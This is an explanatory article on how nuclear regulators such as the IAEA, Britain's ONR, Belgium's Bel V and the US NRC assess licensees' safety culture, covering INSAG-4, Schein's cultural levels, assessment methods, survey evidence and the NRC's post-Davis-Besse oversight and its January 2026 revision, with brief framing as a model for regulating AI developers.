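# Nuclear regulators' oversight of licensee safety culture as a model for AI regulators

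## What safety culture is and why nuclear regulators examine it

Safety culture is the shared attitudes, assumptions and practices that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. The term comes from the nuclear industry, and nuclear regulators in many countries now examine operators' safety culture as well as their equipment and paperwork. Regulators try not to dictate that culture, because the operator has to remain responsible for it. Several writers on AI governance have proposed that regulators examine the safety culture of companies developing the most capable AI models in a similar way.

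In nuclear regulation, the licensee is the organisation that holds the licence to run a nuclear installation, such as a power plant, a research reactor, an enrichment plant or a store for spent fuel. The regulator is the public body that grants the licence, sets requirements and inspects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body that publishes safety standards. The first of its fundamental safety principles places "prime responsibility for safety" on whoever runs the facility that creates the radiation risk. The regulator's job, according to the IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of Safety Culture in Nuclear Installations* (TECDOC-1707, 2013), is to make sure that the licensee properly discharges that responsibility. If a pump fails for lack of maintenance, the licensee is still responsible, even if an inspector had passed the pump.

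Inspectors see only a small part of what happens at a nuclear plant, and people they never watch make most of the decisions that keep it safe. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) explains why those people's habits of mind matter. The report is by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the agency's Director General. INSAG held that, apart from acts of God, any problem at a nuclear plant originates in some way in human error, but that people are also very good at detecting and removing problems before they do harm. An operating organisation therefore has to prevent errors and make use of people's vigilance, and written procedures alone do neither. Regulators also examine safety culture because weaknesses in how an organisation treats safety can exist for years before they contribute to an accident. According to the IAEA, the purpose of oversight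 is to find these weaknesses early enough for the licensee to correct them.

### Chernobyl and the 1991 definition

INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its summary report on the review meeting that followed the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Two years later, in a report on basic safety principles, it made safety culture a fundamental principle of management and wrote of "an all pervading safety thinking". The term "safety culture" came into wide use, but its meaning remained open and nobody had explained how to assess it. INSAG wrote its 1991 report, usually cited as INSAG-4, to fill both gaps.

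INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the combination of characteristics and attitudes, among both individuals and organisations, that makes sure safety issues at nuclear plants, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". Under this definition, each issue should get attention in proportion to its importance, so staff must be able to tell an important issue from a trivial one.

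INSAG stressed that safety culture is "attitudinal as well as structural". The structural side is the framework that management provides: a written safety policy, clear lines of authority, enough experienced staff, and an internal unit that scrutinises safety practices and reports to senior managers. The attitudinal side is how staff at every level respond to that framework. INSAG-4 treats good practices as essential to safety culture, but not enough if people apply them mechanically, without alertness or judgement.

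INSAG-4 predicted that everyone who read its description of safety culture would say "But this is what we do already". It therefore included an appendix of questions for organisations to ask themselves, with a request not to use it as a yes/no checklist. All later oversight depends on INSAG-4's assumption that personal dedication and a questioning attitude, though intangible, lead to tangible results that an assessor can use to test for those underlying qualities.

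The definition has changed only modestly since. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, reproduces a more recent IAEA version that adds "behaviors" to the characteristics and attitudes, and "institutions" to the individuals and organisations. The balance between formal systems and people's commitment has stayed. In the foreword to the IAEA's *INSAG-15* (2002), a follow-up report, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, wrote that engineered safeguards and formal management systems are essential and that winning the commitment of the workforce is "equally important".

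### Schein's three levels

The IAEA turned to Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a theory of what underlies the tangible results. His paper for an IAEA meeting, *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014), describes culture as what a group has learned in working out how to survive in its environment and how to hold together. People repeat what worked until they stop noticing that they do it, and they teach it to newcomers as the correct way to behave. Even a long-serving member may be unable to explain the reason for it.

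Schein sorts culture into three levels, from the most visible to the least:

- Artefacts are whatever an observer can see, hear or feel, including buildings, documents, routines and behaviour.
- Espoused values are the values that an organisation and its members say they support.
- Basic assumptions are beliefs that members take for granted so completely that they do not consciously hold them.

Suppose that the management of a power plant declares that safety comes first, which is an espoused value. Some artefacts at the plant fit the declaration, such as posters at the gate and tidy logbooks. Others may not, such as a bonus that depends on how much electricity the plant delivers, or a maintenance crew that skips a test to restart the reactor on schedule. An unwritten assumption that lost output is a real cost and accidents happen at other plants might explain the skipped test better than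 the declaration does. Most of the staff would sincerely deny holding this assumption.

The IAEA gives a similar example of a firm that calls safety a priority while its employees take risks to meet production targets. Such inconsistencies are useful evidence that something other than the stated value is driving behaviour. Schein's favourite example concerns teamwork. He observes that most American organisations espouse it but pay and promote people individually. Asking why eventually reveals an assumption that only individuals can be held accountable.

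Anyone inspecting a culture faces two complications. First, cultures change slowly, because shared assumptions make life predictable and people resist losing them. The IAEA warns that anyone who expects to manipulate a culture at will is sure to fail. Second, an organisation rarely has just one culture. Schein distinguishes at least three subcultures in every organisation: executives, who think mostly about finances; engineers, who want to design human error out of the system; and operators, who have to cope with surprises. He quotes an executive who wanted "the world's best and cost effective safety program" without realising that cost was his real concern. At the imaginary plant, the managers who wrote the declaration and the crew that skipped the test may well hold different assumptions. If so, a single verdict on "the plant's culture" would not accurately describe either group.

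### What a strong safety culture looks like

Schein's levels describe any culture, healthy or not. To judge one, a regulator or a licensee also needs an account of what a strong safety culture contains. The IAEA's account has five characteristics, which it set out in a 2009 safety guide for nuclear installations and repeated in the IAEA's *Guidelines for Safety Culture Self-Assessment for the Regulatory Body* (2019):

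1. People in the organisation clearly recognise safety as a value.
2. Leadership for safety is clear.
3. It is clear who is accountable for safety.
4. Safety forms part of every activity.
5. Learning drives safety.

The IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), a late draft of a guide that the agency published in May 2026, lists ten traits: individual responsibility, a questioning attitude, communication, leader responsibility, decision-making, a respectful work environment, continuous learning, problem identification and resolution, raising concerns, and work planning. The agency drew them from a 2020 model meant to bring national frameworks closer together. Each trait has more specific attributes. Under decision-making, for example, individuals should show that an action is safe before they proceed, rather than proceeding until someone proves it unsafe. The draft replaces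 one older guide but still refers readers to the 2009 guide for recommendations on nuclear installations, so the five characteristics and the ten traits coexist.

Schein himself doubted that lists of this kind were much use. In his 2014 paper he called a criterion such as "there must be trust in the organization" broad but relatively useless, and he thought that a careful comparison of how Japanese, French, German and American plants handle trust and hierarchy would teach more. He also pointed out that safety is a goal, not a group, so strictly speaking it cannot have a culture. Groups hold assumptions that bear on safety, and these vary by industry, occupation and country. He concluded that "there is no ideal safety culture".

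This is an awkward conclusion for the IAEA, which borrowed his theory and then added a list of five characteristics to it. The objection is strongest against an assessor who ticks off the characteristics one by one, since almost any organisation can produce a document to match each. It is weaker against the procedure in the IAEA's 2019 guidelines, where assessors first describe the assumptions they find and then compare them with the five characteristics. In the guidelines, the IAEA also accepts that a culture is not good or bad in itself, and that some of a group's assumptions may favour safe behaviour while others work against it.

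### Management systems, compliance and safety climate

People often confuse safety culture with three other things that are easier to examine.

The first is the safety management system, the organisation's formal arrangements for achieving its safety objectives: its structure, resources, processes and documented policies. A plant can buy a management system from a consultant and still have staff who don't follow it when nobody is looking. But the system and the culture are closely connected. The IAEA requires licensees to use the management system to promote and support a strong safety culture, for instance by reinforcing "a learning and questioning attitude at all levels". The glossary of the IAEA's TECDOC-1707 even counts organisational culture as part of the management system. In practice, a regulator can read the system's documents, but it has to infer the culture from how people treat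 them.

Compliance with rules is also different from safety culture. An inspector who checks compliance compares something observable with a written requirement. For example, the inspector may check whether the crew did the test, whether the operator's training is up to date, or whether the valve is in the position that the procedure specifies. The IAEA concludes that these checks give access to the artefacts of a culture, but not to its espoused values or basic assumptions. This is slightly overstated, since a safety policy states espoused values and an inspector can read it. But the inspector cannot learn from the policy whether anyone acts on it.

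The basic assumptions are harder to identify because the same artefact can have several causes. Suppose an inspector finds that workers are not following a procedure. The IAEA lists several possible explanations: the procedure may be out of date because the plant lacks qualified people to revise it, staff may know it is wrong but be reluctant to report the error, supervisors may never visit the work area, or the workers may have grown complacent. Each cause needs a different remedy. Schein describes utility workers in New York who broke the rule on wearing safety glasses in manholes because the glasses steamed up on hot days and they could not see what they were doing. Penalising them would not have fixed the problem with the glasses.

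Full compliance is ambiguous too. A plant may have a clean record because its staff look for problems and fix them, or because they have learned what inspectors check. The IAEA's 2019 guidelines call it impossible to infer basic assumptions from artefacts alone. INSAG was more optimistic in 1991, hoping that tangible signs could serve as indicators of intangible attitudes. The two positions are compatible if assessors use the signs to decide where to ask questions, then find the answers by other means, chiefly by talking to the people concerned. Regulators therefore combine several methods of assessment rather than relying on inspection records alone.

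Safety climate, the third, is how employees perceive and feel about safety in their organisation at a particular time. Questionnaires mostly measure climate. Schein places it at the surface, among the artefacts. He argues that most surveys that claim to measure culture cover only selected elements of it and deal largely with how employees feel about their organisation. Surveys have difficulty detecting assumptions that people do not know they hold. At the imaginary power plant, staff could truthfully report that they feel safe at work and that managers talk about safety all the time, and the plant would score highly. The IAEA still finds surveys useful as a start. In its method for self-assessment, in which an organisation reviews its own safety culture, a questionnaire usually comes first, to explore how staff perceive the visible signs. Interviews, observations and group discussions can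 then go deeper.

### The status of TECDOC-1707

In March 2013 the IAEA published TECDOC-1707, the main international guidance for regulators on overseeing a licensee's safety culture, which covers most of these concepts. It grew out of international meetings where regulators compared their methods, and out of two projects in 2010 and 2011 in which 30 experts from 17 countries helped the Bulgarian and Romanian regulators develop a process for overseeing safety culture. The projects were part of a Norwegian programme of cooperation with the two countries. The report describes approaches already in use in various countries, gives their advantages and drawbacks, and proposes a procedure that any regulator could adapt.

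TECDOC-1707 is not a binding standard. The IAEA issues its standards in a separate series with three tiers (fundamentals, requirements and guides), and lists TECDOCs among "related publications" that offer examples and methods to support them. According to an editorial note, the agency's editorial staff did not edit TECDOC-1707. Even the standards generally bind a licensee only where national law or a licence condition adopts them. Regulators are therefore free to disregard TECDOC-1707, and still need their own legal basis if they follow it.

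For that basis, the report relies on a general requirement that organisations promote a strong safety culture, but the requirement does not specify how. In 2013 it was in GS-R-3, *The Management System for Facilities and Activities*, a standard from 2006. The IAEA (2016) has since replaced that standard with GSR Part 2, *Leadership and Management for Safety*, which treats both leadership and the management system as conditions of a strong safety culture.

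GSR Part 2 also requires more of licensees than GS-R-3, which it replaced. GS-R-3 already obliged managers to carry out self-assessments that covered the improvement of safety culture. Under GSR Part 2, as quoted in the IAEA's 2025 draft guide, senior management must regularly commission assessments of safety culture and of leadership for safety, involve recognised experts in the self-assessments, and communicate the results at all levels of the organisation. These duties fall on the licensee's own managers, in keeping with the principle of prime responsibility. The regulator can check whether an assessment took place and who heard the results, even where it cannot directly observe the assumptions that the assessment was meant to uncover.

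## How a regulator assesses a licensee's safety culture

TECDOC-1707 describes six approaches to assessing a licensee's safety culture. They range from reading the licensee's self-assessment to sending the regulator's own team to examine the plant.

### Six approaches and their ratings

In a self-assessment review, the regulator studies the results of the licensee's own assessment of its culture, and sometimes how the licensee carried it out. *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes what its inspectors should look for. Like the IAEA, ONR favours a survey followed by interviews, group discussions or observation, and it usually considers a survey alone inadequate. More than 30% of staff should complete the survey, and interviewers should not rely only on volunteers, because people who hold back often have views worth hearing.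 Interviewing should continue until it yields nothing new, which takes an experienced assessor roughly 16 interviews or eight group sessions.

An independent assessment comes from an outside body, such as a consultancy, a university or a team from other licensees, and the regulator uses the results in the same way. ONR wants these assessors to be "culturally distinct" from the licensee because insiders share the assumptions the assessment has to uncover.

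Regulators also meet the licensee's senior managers to discuss its safety culture programme, signs of decline, or lessons from accidents elsewhere. In a focused on-site review, the regulator examines the culture across as many parts of the organisation as it can, sometimes in response to an event. The other two approaches draw on work inspectors already do in overseeing the management system and carrying out routine inspections.

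The IAEA rates each approach on what it demands of the regulator and on the accuracy of the "safety culture picture" it produces. This is the IAEA's term for the regulator's current understanding of a licensee's culture, which is open to revision.

| Approach | Accuracy of the picture | Effort | Involvement of the regulator's senior managers | Specialist skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of self-assessment | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
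| Review of independent assessment | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Meetings with senior management | Limited | Medium | High | Medium |
| Focused on-site review | Realistic | High | Medium | High |
| Oversight of management system | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Routine inspection | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and several come with conditions. The ratings for self-assessments and independent assessments assume skilled and experienced reviewers. Oversight of the management system is less accurate if inspectors look only at its formal side, and routine inspection is rated "medium" only if the regulator analyses the data for trends. Meetings with senior managers are rated least accurate, presumably because executives can describe the values they support more easily than what happens on a night shift. The IAEA still considers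 these meetings useful for building a shared understanding.

Even the focused on-site review gives depth only at one moment, while routine inspection gives a long but shallow history. The IAEA therefore recommends combining approaches so that together they cover all the licensee's activities. The right mix depends on the regulator's resources, legal powers and relationship with the licensee, and on the assessments the licensee already makes.

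### From separate facts to a picture

The IAEA sets out a six-phase process: preparation, selection of approaches, development of a common understanding, data collection and analysis, communication with the licensee, and follow-up. During preparation, the regulator identifies its legal basis, secures the commitment of its own senior managers, recruits or trains specialists in human and organisational factors, and tells licensees what it is going to do. After choosing its approaches, it discusses the basic concepts with licensees so both sides mean the same thing by "safety culture".

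The regulator gathers facts from observations, interviews, event reports, documents and discussions with managers. It records each fact with its context and looks for examples of both strong and weak performance. It then sorts the facts using a framework, which can be the IAEA's five characteristics of a strong safety culture or a simple list of the plant's technical areas. For each fact, analysts ask what people intended to do, what they did, and whether something similar has happened before.

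A team with expertise in engineering, human factors and regulation does this work. One pass rarely produces a reliable picture, so the team collects more data wherever its first interpretation is uncertain. Sometimes the evidence conflicts. For example, managers might say that anyone can report a mistake, while mechanics say that they keep quiet. In the IAEA's experience, such conflicts often disappear once the team looks at the underlying assumptions. In this example, managers may sincerely welcome reports, while mechanics assume that a reported mistake will count against them.

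The regulator then presents the picture to the licensee for discussion. The meeting should end with agreement on next steps and a record of what the licensee has committed to do. During follow-up, the regulator gathers more data to see whether the licensee's actions have changed the picture, and the cycle begins again.

The IAEA warns regulators against vague conclusions about a whole culture, such as that it is "good or bad", because the subject is complex and sensitive. A verdict of "bad" also does not tell the licensee what to change, and it gives managers a reason to defend themselves when the process depends on their talking openly. A verdict of "good" may encourage complacency and hide a weak department behind several strong ones. If the regulator identifies an unforeseen radiation risk, it must still require the licensee to reduce that risk, even if nobody has broken a rule.

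### A worked example

An appendix to TECDOC-1707 illustrates how a regulator gradually forms a view of a licensee's safety culture. During an inspection of training at a plant, trainees complain that they have no printed course materials. The trainer explains that the printer is broken and a replacement will arrive in a few weeks. A broken printer is little evidence about safety culture, and the regulator has no grounds to act.

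The regulator then reads in one of the licensee's reports that the training budget has fallen by 20% in a year. This is more worrying, but no rule requires the licensee to maintain the budget, and the plant might be buying the same training more cheaply. When asked, the plant director says that managers analysed the effects of the cut, and shows the regulator the minutes of the meeting. Only the logistics of the courses suffered, and there is no record of further complaints. If the regulator had relied only on meetings with senior management, it would probably have closed the matter here.

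Other concerns about training lead the regulator to look again at events from a few months earlier. In two of them, operators whose refresher training in radiation protection was overdue made errors. The delay did not directly cause either event, so it does not prove that poor training is making the plant unsafe, but it is a reason to interview the training staff. The regulator finds that they are overloaded. They have to develop new courses because of changes to the installation, and apply new quality assurance procedures. Two administrators have retired and not been replaced, and absenteeism is high. Without the earlier findings, the regulator might have taken this for an ordinary complaint about workload.

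Finally, the regulator consults its own previous annual report, which had already raised a "problem of quality of training". The licensee had responded with new quality assurance procedures and correctly recorded them in its corrective action plan. This formally dealt with the problem, but the procedures now add to the trainers' overload.

The IAEA does not state a conclusion, but the most plausible one is that this licensee tends to respond to safety concerns by adding procedures, without checking whether anyone has time to apply them. The regulator could test this in the next round by looking at how the licensee responded to concerns in other departments. The facts do not show that the overload contributed to the operators' errors, or that the director concealed anything. But they reflect somewhat badly on the regulator, whose earlier finding identified a problem but not its cause. The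 IAEA advises continuing to ask why until the answer is something the organisation cannot correct.

### Romania and Belgium

Romania and Belgium both gather much of their information through inspectors' ordinary work. Romania's regulator, CNCAN, based its guidelines on the 37 attributes that the IAEA lists under its five characteristics of safety culture. The guidelines help inspectors and reviewers recognise and collect information relevant to safety culture during routine activities. For instance, an inspector checking maintenance records might notice that staff had left known faults unreported, and could record this under the relevant attribute.

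This gives technical inspectors a common vocabulary without requiring them to be psychologists. However, ONR warns that surveys built on the IAEA's current model may lack validity, because research found that several attributes do not relate to the dimension they are grouped under. An earlier study of the five-characteristic model reached similar conclusions. Both criticisms concern surveys, but inspectors who sort facts under the same headings may have the same problem.

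Benoît Bernard of Bel V, the subsidiary of Belgium's nuclear regulator that inspects installations, describes the Belgian model in *Safety Culture Oversight* (2018). After any contact with a licensee, even a phone call, an inspector can fill in an observation sheet. The sheet records what happened, the context, which of the IAEA's safety culture attributes are involved, and an argument for why the fact bears on safety culture. In one of Bernard's examples, a control room operator clears an alarm without checking the alarm card and attributes the alarm to maintenance work. He cannot explain the connection, and the inspector finds no relevant one.

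A coordinator at Bel V then groups the sheets into four dimensions:

- Management system covers policies, procedures and documents.
- Leadership covers what managers say and do.
- Human performance covers how people work in the field.
- Learning covers reporting, assessment and improvement.

Quarterly reviews are meant to catch early signs of trouble, while annual and longer reviews are meant to find deep-rooted problems. In the last step of the Belgian model, the coordinator looks for connections between the dimensions, and this step is where the model differs most from a list of attributes. Bel V presents a summary to the licensee every year.

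Bernard applies the model to a nuclear power plant that had repeatedly breached its operating rules, for instance by carrying out tests late or leaving valves in the wrong position. The assessment used 199 observations from three years. Senior managers were involved in safety, and field managers made some cautious decisions, but managers mostly appeared in the field after something had gone wrong. Staff followed procedures loosely and treated safety-related work as routine. The plant investigated technical causes well but was reluctant to tackle recurring organisational ones. According to Bernard, because managers were rarely present, the rules lost their meaning, work became routine, and people stopped feeling responsible for it.

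The explanation is coherent, and several assessments had produced similar findings. But Bel V already knew that the plant was breaking rules, so the case shows that the model can explain problems but doesn't show whether it can predict them. Bernard does not compare the plant with one that had a clean record, or report whether the breaches stopped.

Another Belgian case gives some evidence that an assessment can influence a licensee. Bel V had used the term "HOF-fatalism" for a belief at one installation that little could be done about human and organisational factors (HOF). Some weeks later, the head of the safety department explained HOF-fatalism at length to an inspector, before realising that the inspector might have written the assessment. The licensee had evidently absorbed the criticism, although doing so is not in itself an improvement in safety.

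### Whether assessments track safety performance

Evidence linking safety culture to nuclear safety was scarce for a long time. In a 2002 report, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) noted that such evidence was easier to find for the chemical industry than for nuclear power plants.

The most direct test since then is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). The researchers analysed a summer 2010 survey with 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the country's operating plants. Staff rated their agreement with statements about topics such as management commitment, decision-making and training. The researchers compared each site's average score on 60 of these statements with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

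A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Here a negative figure means that sites with higher culture scores tended to have fewer problems. The table shows the correlations for nine of the measures, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings attributed to behaviour related to safety culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
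| Findings about identifying and resolving problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns and complaints reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost through unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Industrial accidents to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

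Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, where chance would produce about one. But the relationships were modest. Culture scores and unplanned shutdowns in 2010 shared about 14% of their variation (the square of their correlation), so a regulator could not reliably use survey scores to predict which plant would have the next shutdown.

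Some of the correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear. When inspectors attribute a finding to a behaviour related to safety culture, they are already judging the culture, so a correlation with these findings shows that staff and inspectors tend to agree. That is useful, but it isn't independent evidence of safety. Shutdowns and chemical impurities are better tests. The accident rate was unrelated to the overall score in both years, which fits ONR's warning that an organisation can manage everyday workplace safety well without having a culture that controls its major hazards.

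Morrow and colleagues stress that their results cannot establish cause. Several recent shutdowns may lead staff to think less of their plant's culture, and ample funding might improve both the survey scores and the equipment. The 2011 figures help a little, since they come after the survey, but a plant with problems in one year is likely to have them in the next. They also point out that no established threshold separates healthy scores from unhealthy ones, which is another reason to avoid verdicts.

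Later British work has larger samples but weaker measures of performance. Siegl, Clarke and colleagues, in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* (2023), developed a survey for ONR and tested it on 952 people, then on another sample of 3,480, drawn from 15 of the country's 17 licensees. Culture scores explained 48% of the variation in how staff rated their organisation's safety performance, and 17% of the variation in how they rated their own. The same people rated both culture and performance, so a cheerful employee would tend to rate both high and a disgruntled one would tend to rate both low.

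The researchers wanted to use real performance data but found no common basis for comparing sites. Incident figures partly reflect how willing staff are to report, so a plant with a healthy culture can look worse than one where people keep quiet. The researchers instead used 186 ratings that 67 ONR inspectors gave the licensees they inspected, so they were again comparing one set of opinions with another. ONR announced in *New safety culture measurement tool developed for Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) that the tool "can predict safety performance" when used alongside other data, which is a stronger claim than the staff ratings support.

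Most importantly, both studies tested surveys. Neither measured whether a regulator's assessment of safety culture, based on interviews, events and years of inspection, tracks safety better or worse than surveys do. The NRC does not use surveys in its own assessments, according to its *Guidance for Evaluating Safety Culture Surveys*.

### Staged answers and inspectors' bias

Staff who expect a regulator to read their answers have a reason to give favourable ones. Bernard lists socially desirable answers as a limit of questionnaires, and the American survey contains a likely example. Staff rated their personal responsibility for safety at 6.54 out of 7 on average, the highest score of any factor, but this score was unrelated to most measures of performance. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people judge their own attitudes more favourably than those of their co-workers or organisation.

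One remedy is to lower the stakes. British licensees use the new survey tool for their own purposes, and ONR's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026) explains that the tool sets no targets and does not represent a regulatory judgement. Over half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites adopted it within a year. Another remedy is to compare what people report with what they do. Staff can prepare for a survey or a week-long visit, but would find it much harder to keep up a performance through three years of ordinary inspections, meetings and phone calls.

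NRC's *Interview Techniques for Assessing Safety Culture*, a set of training slides, warns that an interview can bias people's reports of their attitudes more easily than their reports of events. Interviewers should therefore be friendly enough for people to talk, but remain independent and unbiased.

Inspectors can also misjudge what they see. Bernard acknowledges that assessors who work with qualitative data may generalise from a few cases or notice only what falls within their own expertise. Mixed teams and repeated rounds of analysis reduce this risk, as does the Belgian rule that inspectors must write down their reasoning. American assessors can also use checklists of specific behaviours, which *Guidance for Structured Behavioral Observations* recommends for recording observations consistently.

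Even with a checklist, inspectors have to interpret what they observe. Bernard describes a manager who goes into the plant after working hours, checks the work in progress and reports shortcomings to the team. One inspector might record this as commitment to safety, and another as a sign that the manager is absent while the work is being done. A direct test of whether inspectors agree would be to have two teams assess the same plant separately and compare their findings, but Bernard does not report such a trial.

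## How far regulators can go without taking over responsibility

A regulator that finds weaknesses in a licensee's culture must decide how hard to press for change. In TECDOC-1707, the IAEA advises regulators to enforce a general requirement that licensees promote a strong safety culture, but not to prescribe how they do it. The advice draws on INSAG-13, a 1999 report on managing safety at nuclear power plants by the agency's advisory group. That report says the regulator "should not exercise direct control over the management of safety" at a plant or impose detailed requirements on the form of its safety management system.

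### The argument against prescription

The argument has four steps:

1. The licensee is responsible for safety, and therefore for its own safety culture.
2. Rules govern what people do and write down, but not the basic assumptions behind it.
3. If the regulator makes detailed demands about culture, managers learn to satisfy the regulator and stop looking for hazards themselves.
4. The regulator should therefore set a general requirement, watch how the licensee meets it, and discuss what it sees.

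Regulators already issue detailed technical requirements while the licensee remains legally responsible for the plant, so the licensee's responsibility does not by itself rule out prescription. INSAG's concern is that, in practice, detailed control ends up "diminishing and diluting" the responsibility managers take on. If a regulator orders weekly safety meetings and the meetings achieve nothing, managers can say that they did as they were told. The concern is plausible, but the IAEA supports it with INSAG's judgement rather than a comparison of strict and permissive regulators.

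Rules don't change basic assumptions in the short run. But if, as Schein holds, assumptions grow out of what has worked, a rule that changes what works may eventually change them. If the law protects workers who report hazards, and their reports get hazards fixed, staff may stop assuming that it is safer to keep quiet. The regulator still can't order staff to trust a reporting channel, though it can order the licensee to set one up.

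In the IAEA's example of the overloaded trainers, their employer responded to a criticism by adding procedures. This illustrates how licensees learn to satisfy the regulator, even when it has not prescribed anything. If a vague criticism can produce useless paperwork, a general requirement can too, so the regulator has to go back and check what the licensee's response achieved.

Watching and discussing can let a weak culture persist, because managers can agree with the findings and change nothing. Defenders of the approach can reply that the regulator has other powers. It can enforce the general requirement, penalise breaches of technical rules, and order the licensee to reduce unforeseen radiation risks. INSAG-13 also says the regulator should act if the safety management system stops working or safety performance declines.

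This reply doesn't cover cases where a plant's safety culture deteriorates for years while the plant appears to comply with the rules and nobody has identified a specific risk. During that time, the regulator can do little more than try to persuade the licensee to improve.

### Davis-Besse and the American response

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which the plant adds to its cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding back the high-pressure coolant.

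For years, staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid, and rust particles had repeatedly clogged filters inside the reactor building, but the operator, FirstEnergy, treated both as routine nuisances. The NRC, the US regulator, also failed to connect these signs. It considered the plant a good performer, and in late 2001 it let FirstEnergy delay a shutdown for nozzle inspections by several weeks. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

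In 2004, the NRC's commissioners directed their staff to pay more attention to safety culture, and by 2006 the staff had built it into the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC has used since 2000 to inspect and rate operating plants. Inspectors give each finding a colour: Green for very low safety significance, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. The colours help determine a plant's column in a table called the Action Matrix, and plants in higher columns get closer oversight.

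The process takes account of culture partly by classifying the causes of findings. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), an NRC staff paper to the commissioners numbered SECY-25-0045, describes the method. There are three cross-cutting areas: human performance, problem identification and resolution, and safety-conscious work environment, which concerns whether staff feel free to raise concerns. Until 2026, inspectors also chose among 23 more specific cross-cutting aspects, such as conservative decision-making. Six findings with the same aspect within 12 months made a "theme", and enough findings in the same area could also make one. If the same theme lasted for three consecutive assessment periods, the NRC could declare a formal cross-cutting issue.

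Poor performance can also lead the NRC to examine the culture itself. One Yellow finding puts a plant in Column 3, as did three White findings in the same performance area until 2026. Inspectors then determine independently whether weaknesses in safety culture caused the problems or contributed significantly to them. Several Yellow findings or one Red finding put a plant in Column 4, where the NRC does its own, fuller assessment of the culture.

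This arrangement largely leaves the licensee responsible for its own culture, because the NRC identifies the behaviour behind a problem and lets the licensee decide how to fix it. But the NRC carries out its deeper examinations only after performance has visibly declined. Davis-Besse had good ratings, so it would not have triggered a deeper examination before workers found the cavity. Any earlier warning would have had to come from patterns in minor findings.

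### An expectation, not a rule

The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) sets out the commission's expectation that licensees, and suppliers of safety-related components, maintain "a positive safety culture" in proportion to the risks of their work. The commission was concerned about security as well as accidents. At one nuclear power plant, security officers had been sleeping in a "ready room" while on shift. The statement lists traits of a positive culture, including a questioning attitude, which the NRC added to counter complacency.

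The NRC's policy statement on safety culture is not a regulation, and the agency cannot enforce it against a licensee. One public commenter called a policy statement "largely inadequate for purposes of establishing broad-reaching performance standards", and others asked how the agency planned to enforce it. The NRC attributed the criticism to a misunderstanding of policy statements, which it uses to guide its staff and tell others what it expects. This does not explain why it preferred a policy statement to a rule.

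A rule on safety culture would let the NRC act on a weak culture before it led to a technical breach. But inspectors would need a way to test compliance, and there is no accepted threshold for a healthy culture. They might end up checking only whether the licensee had the right documents. Other regulations already let the NRC penalise some symptoms of a weak culture, such as failing to correct known problems or retaliating against workers who raise concerns. Still, the American position is weaker than the IAEA's advice, which includes a general requirement that the regulator enforces.

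### The January 2026 decision

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The NRC's staff then proposed classifying findings only by the three areas. They argued that events often have several causes, so choosing one of 23 aspects was subjective and took inspectors and licensees a lot of time. The programme also rarely led to a formal result. From 2015, licensees crossed the threshold for a theme 18 times, but the NRC declared only two cross-cutting issues.

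Twelve of those 18 themes arose at the area level and six at the aspect level. The NRC staff took this to suggest that areas are a stronger indicator of cultural problems, but the split may only reflect where the NRC had set the thresholds. Areas are also less informative for the licensee, because staff who ignore a procedure and managers who take a risky decision can both be classed under "human performance".

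The staff opposed scrapping the programme and cited evidence that it gave early warning. According to an earlier NRC review, plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as other plants to move out of the best column of the Action Matrix within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event in that time that could have been a step towards a serious accident. The first result is partly circular, since a plant with many minor findings is probably more likely to receive a serious one, so the second is better evidence that themes reflect real problems.

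The commissioners approved the change in January 2026 by three votes to two, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) and the individual vote sheets. Ho Nieh, who voted with the majority, argued in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025) that the programme's safety value did not justify the effort, and that the NRC had never designed its oversight process to predict decline. He thought the agency learned enough about safety culture from other sources, including industry bodies and its resident inspectors, who work permanently at each plant. He cautioned against looking for objective ways to evaluate culture, partly because the NRC has few resources in behavioural science.

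David Wright, in his *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2025), also found the programme too subjective, but he wanted the staff to look for the objective methods that Nieh advised against. Bradley Crowell, the other dissenter, wrote in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that he valued the programme's early indications of decline. Matthew Marzano voted for the change but warned in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* that the NRC still needed an adequate way to detect declining performance. The NRC's decision of 26 January, *Staff Requirements* (2026), made a partial concession by requiring the staff to reconsider the thresholds for themes or propose another objective way of assigning them.

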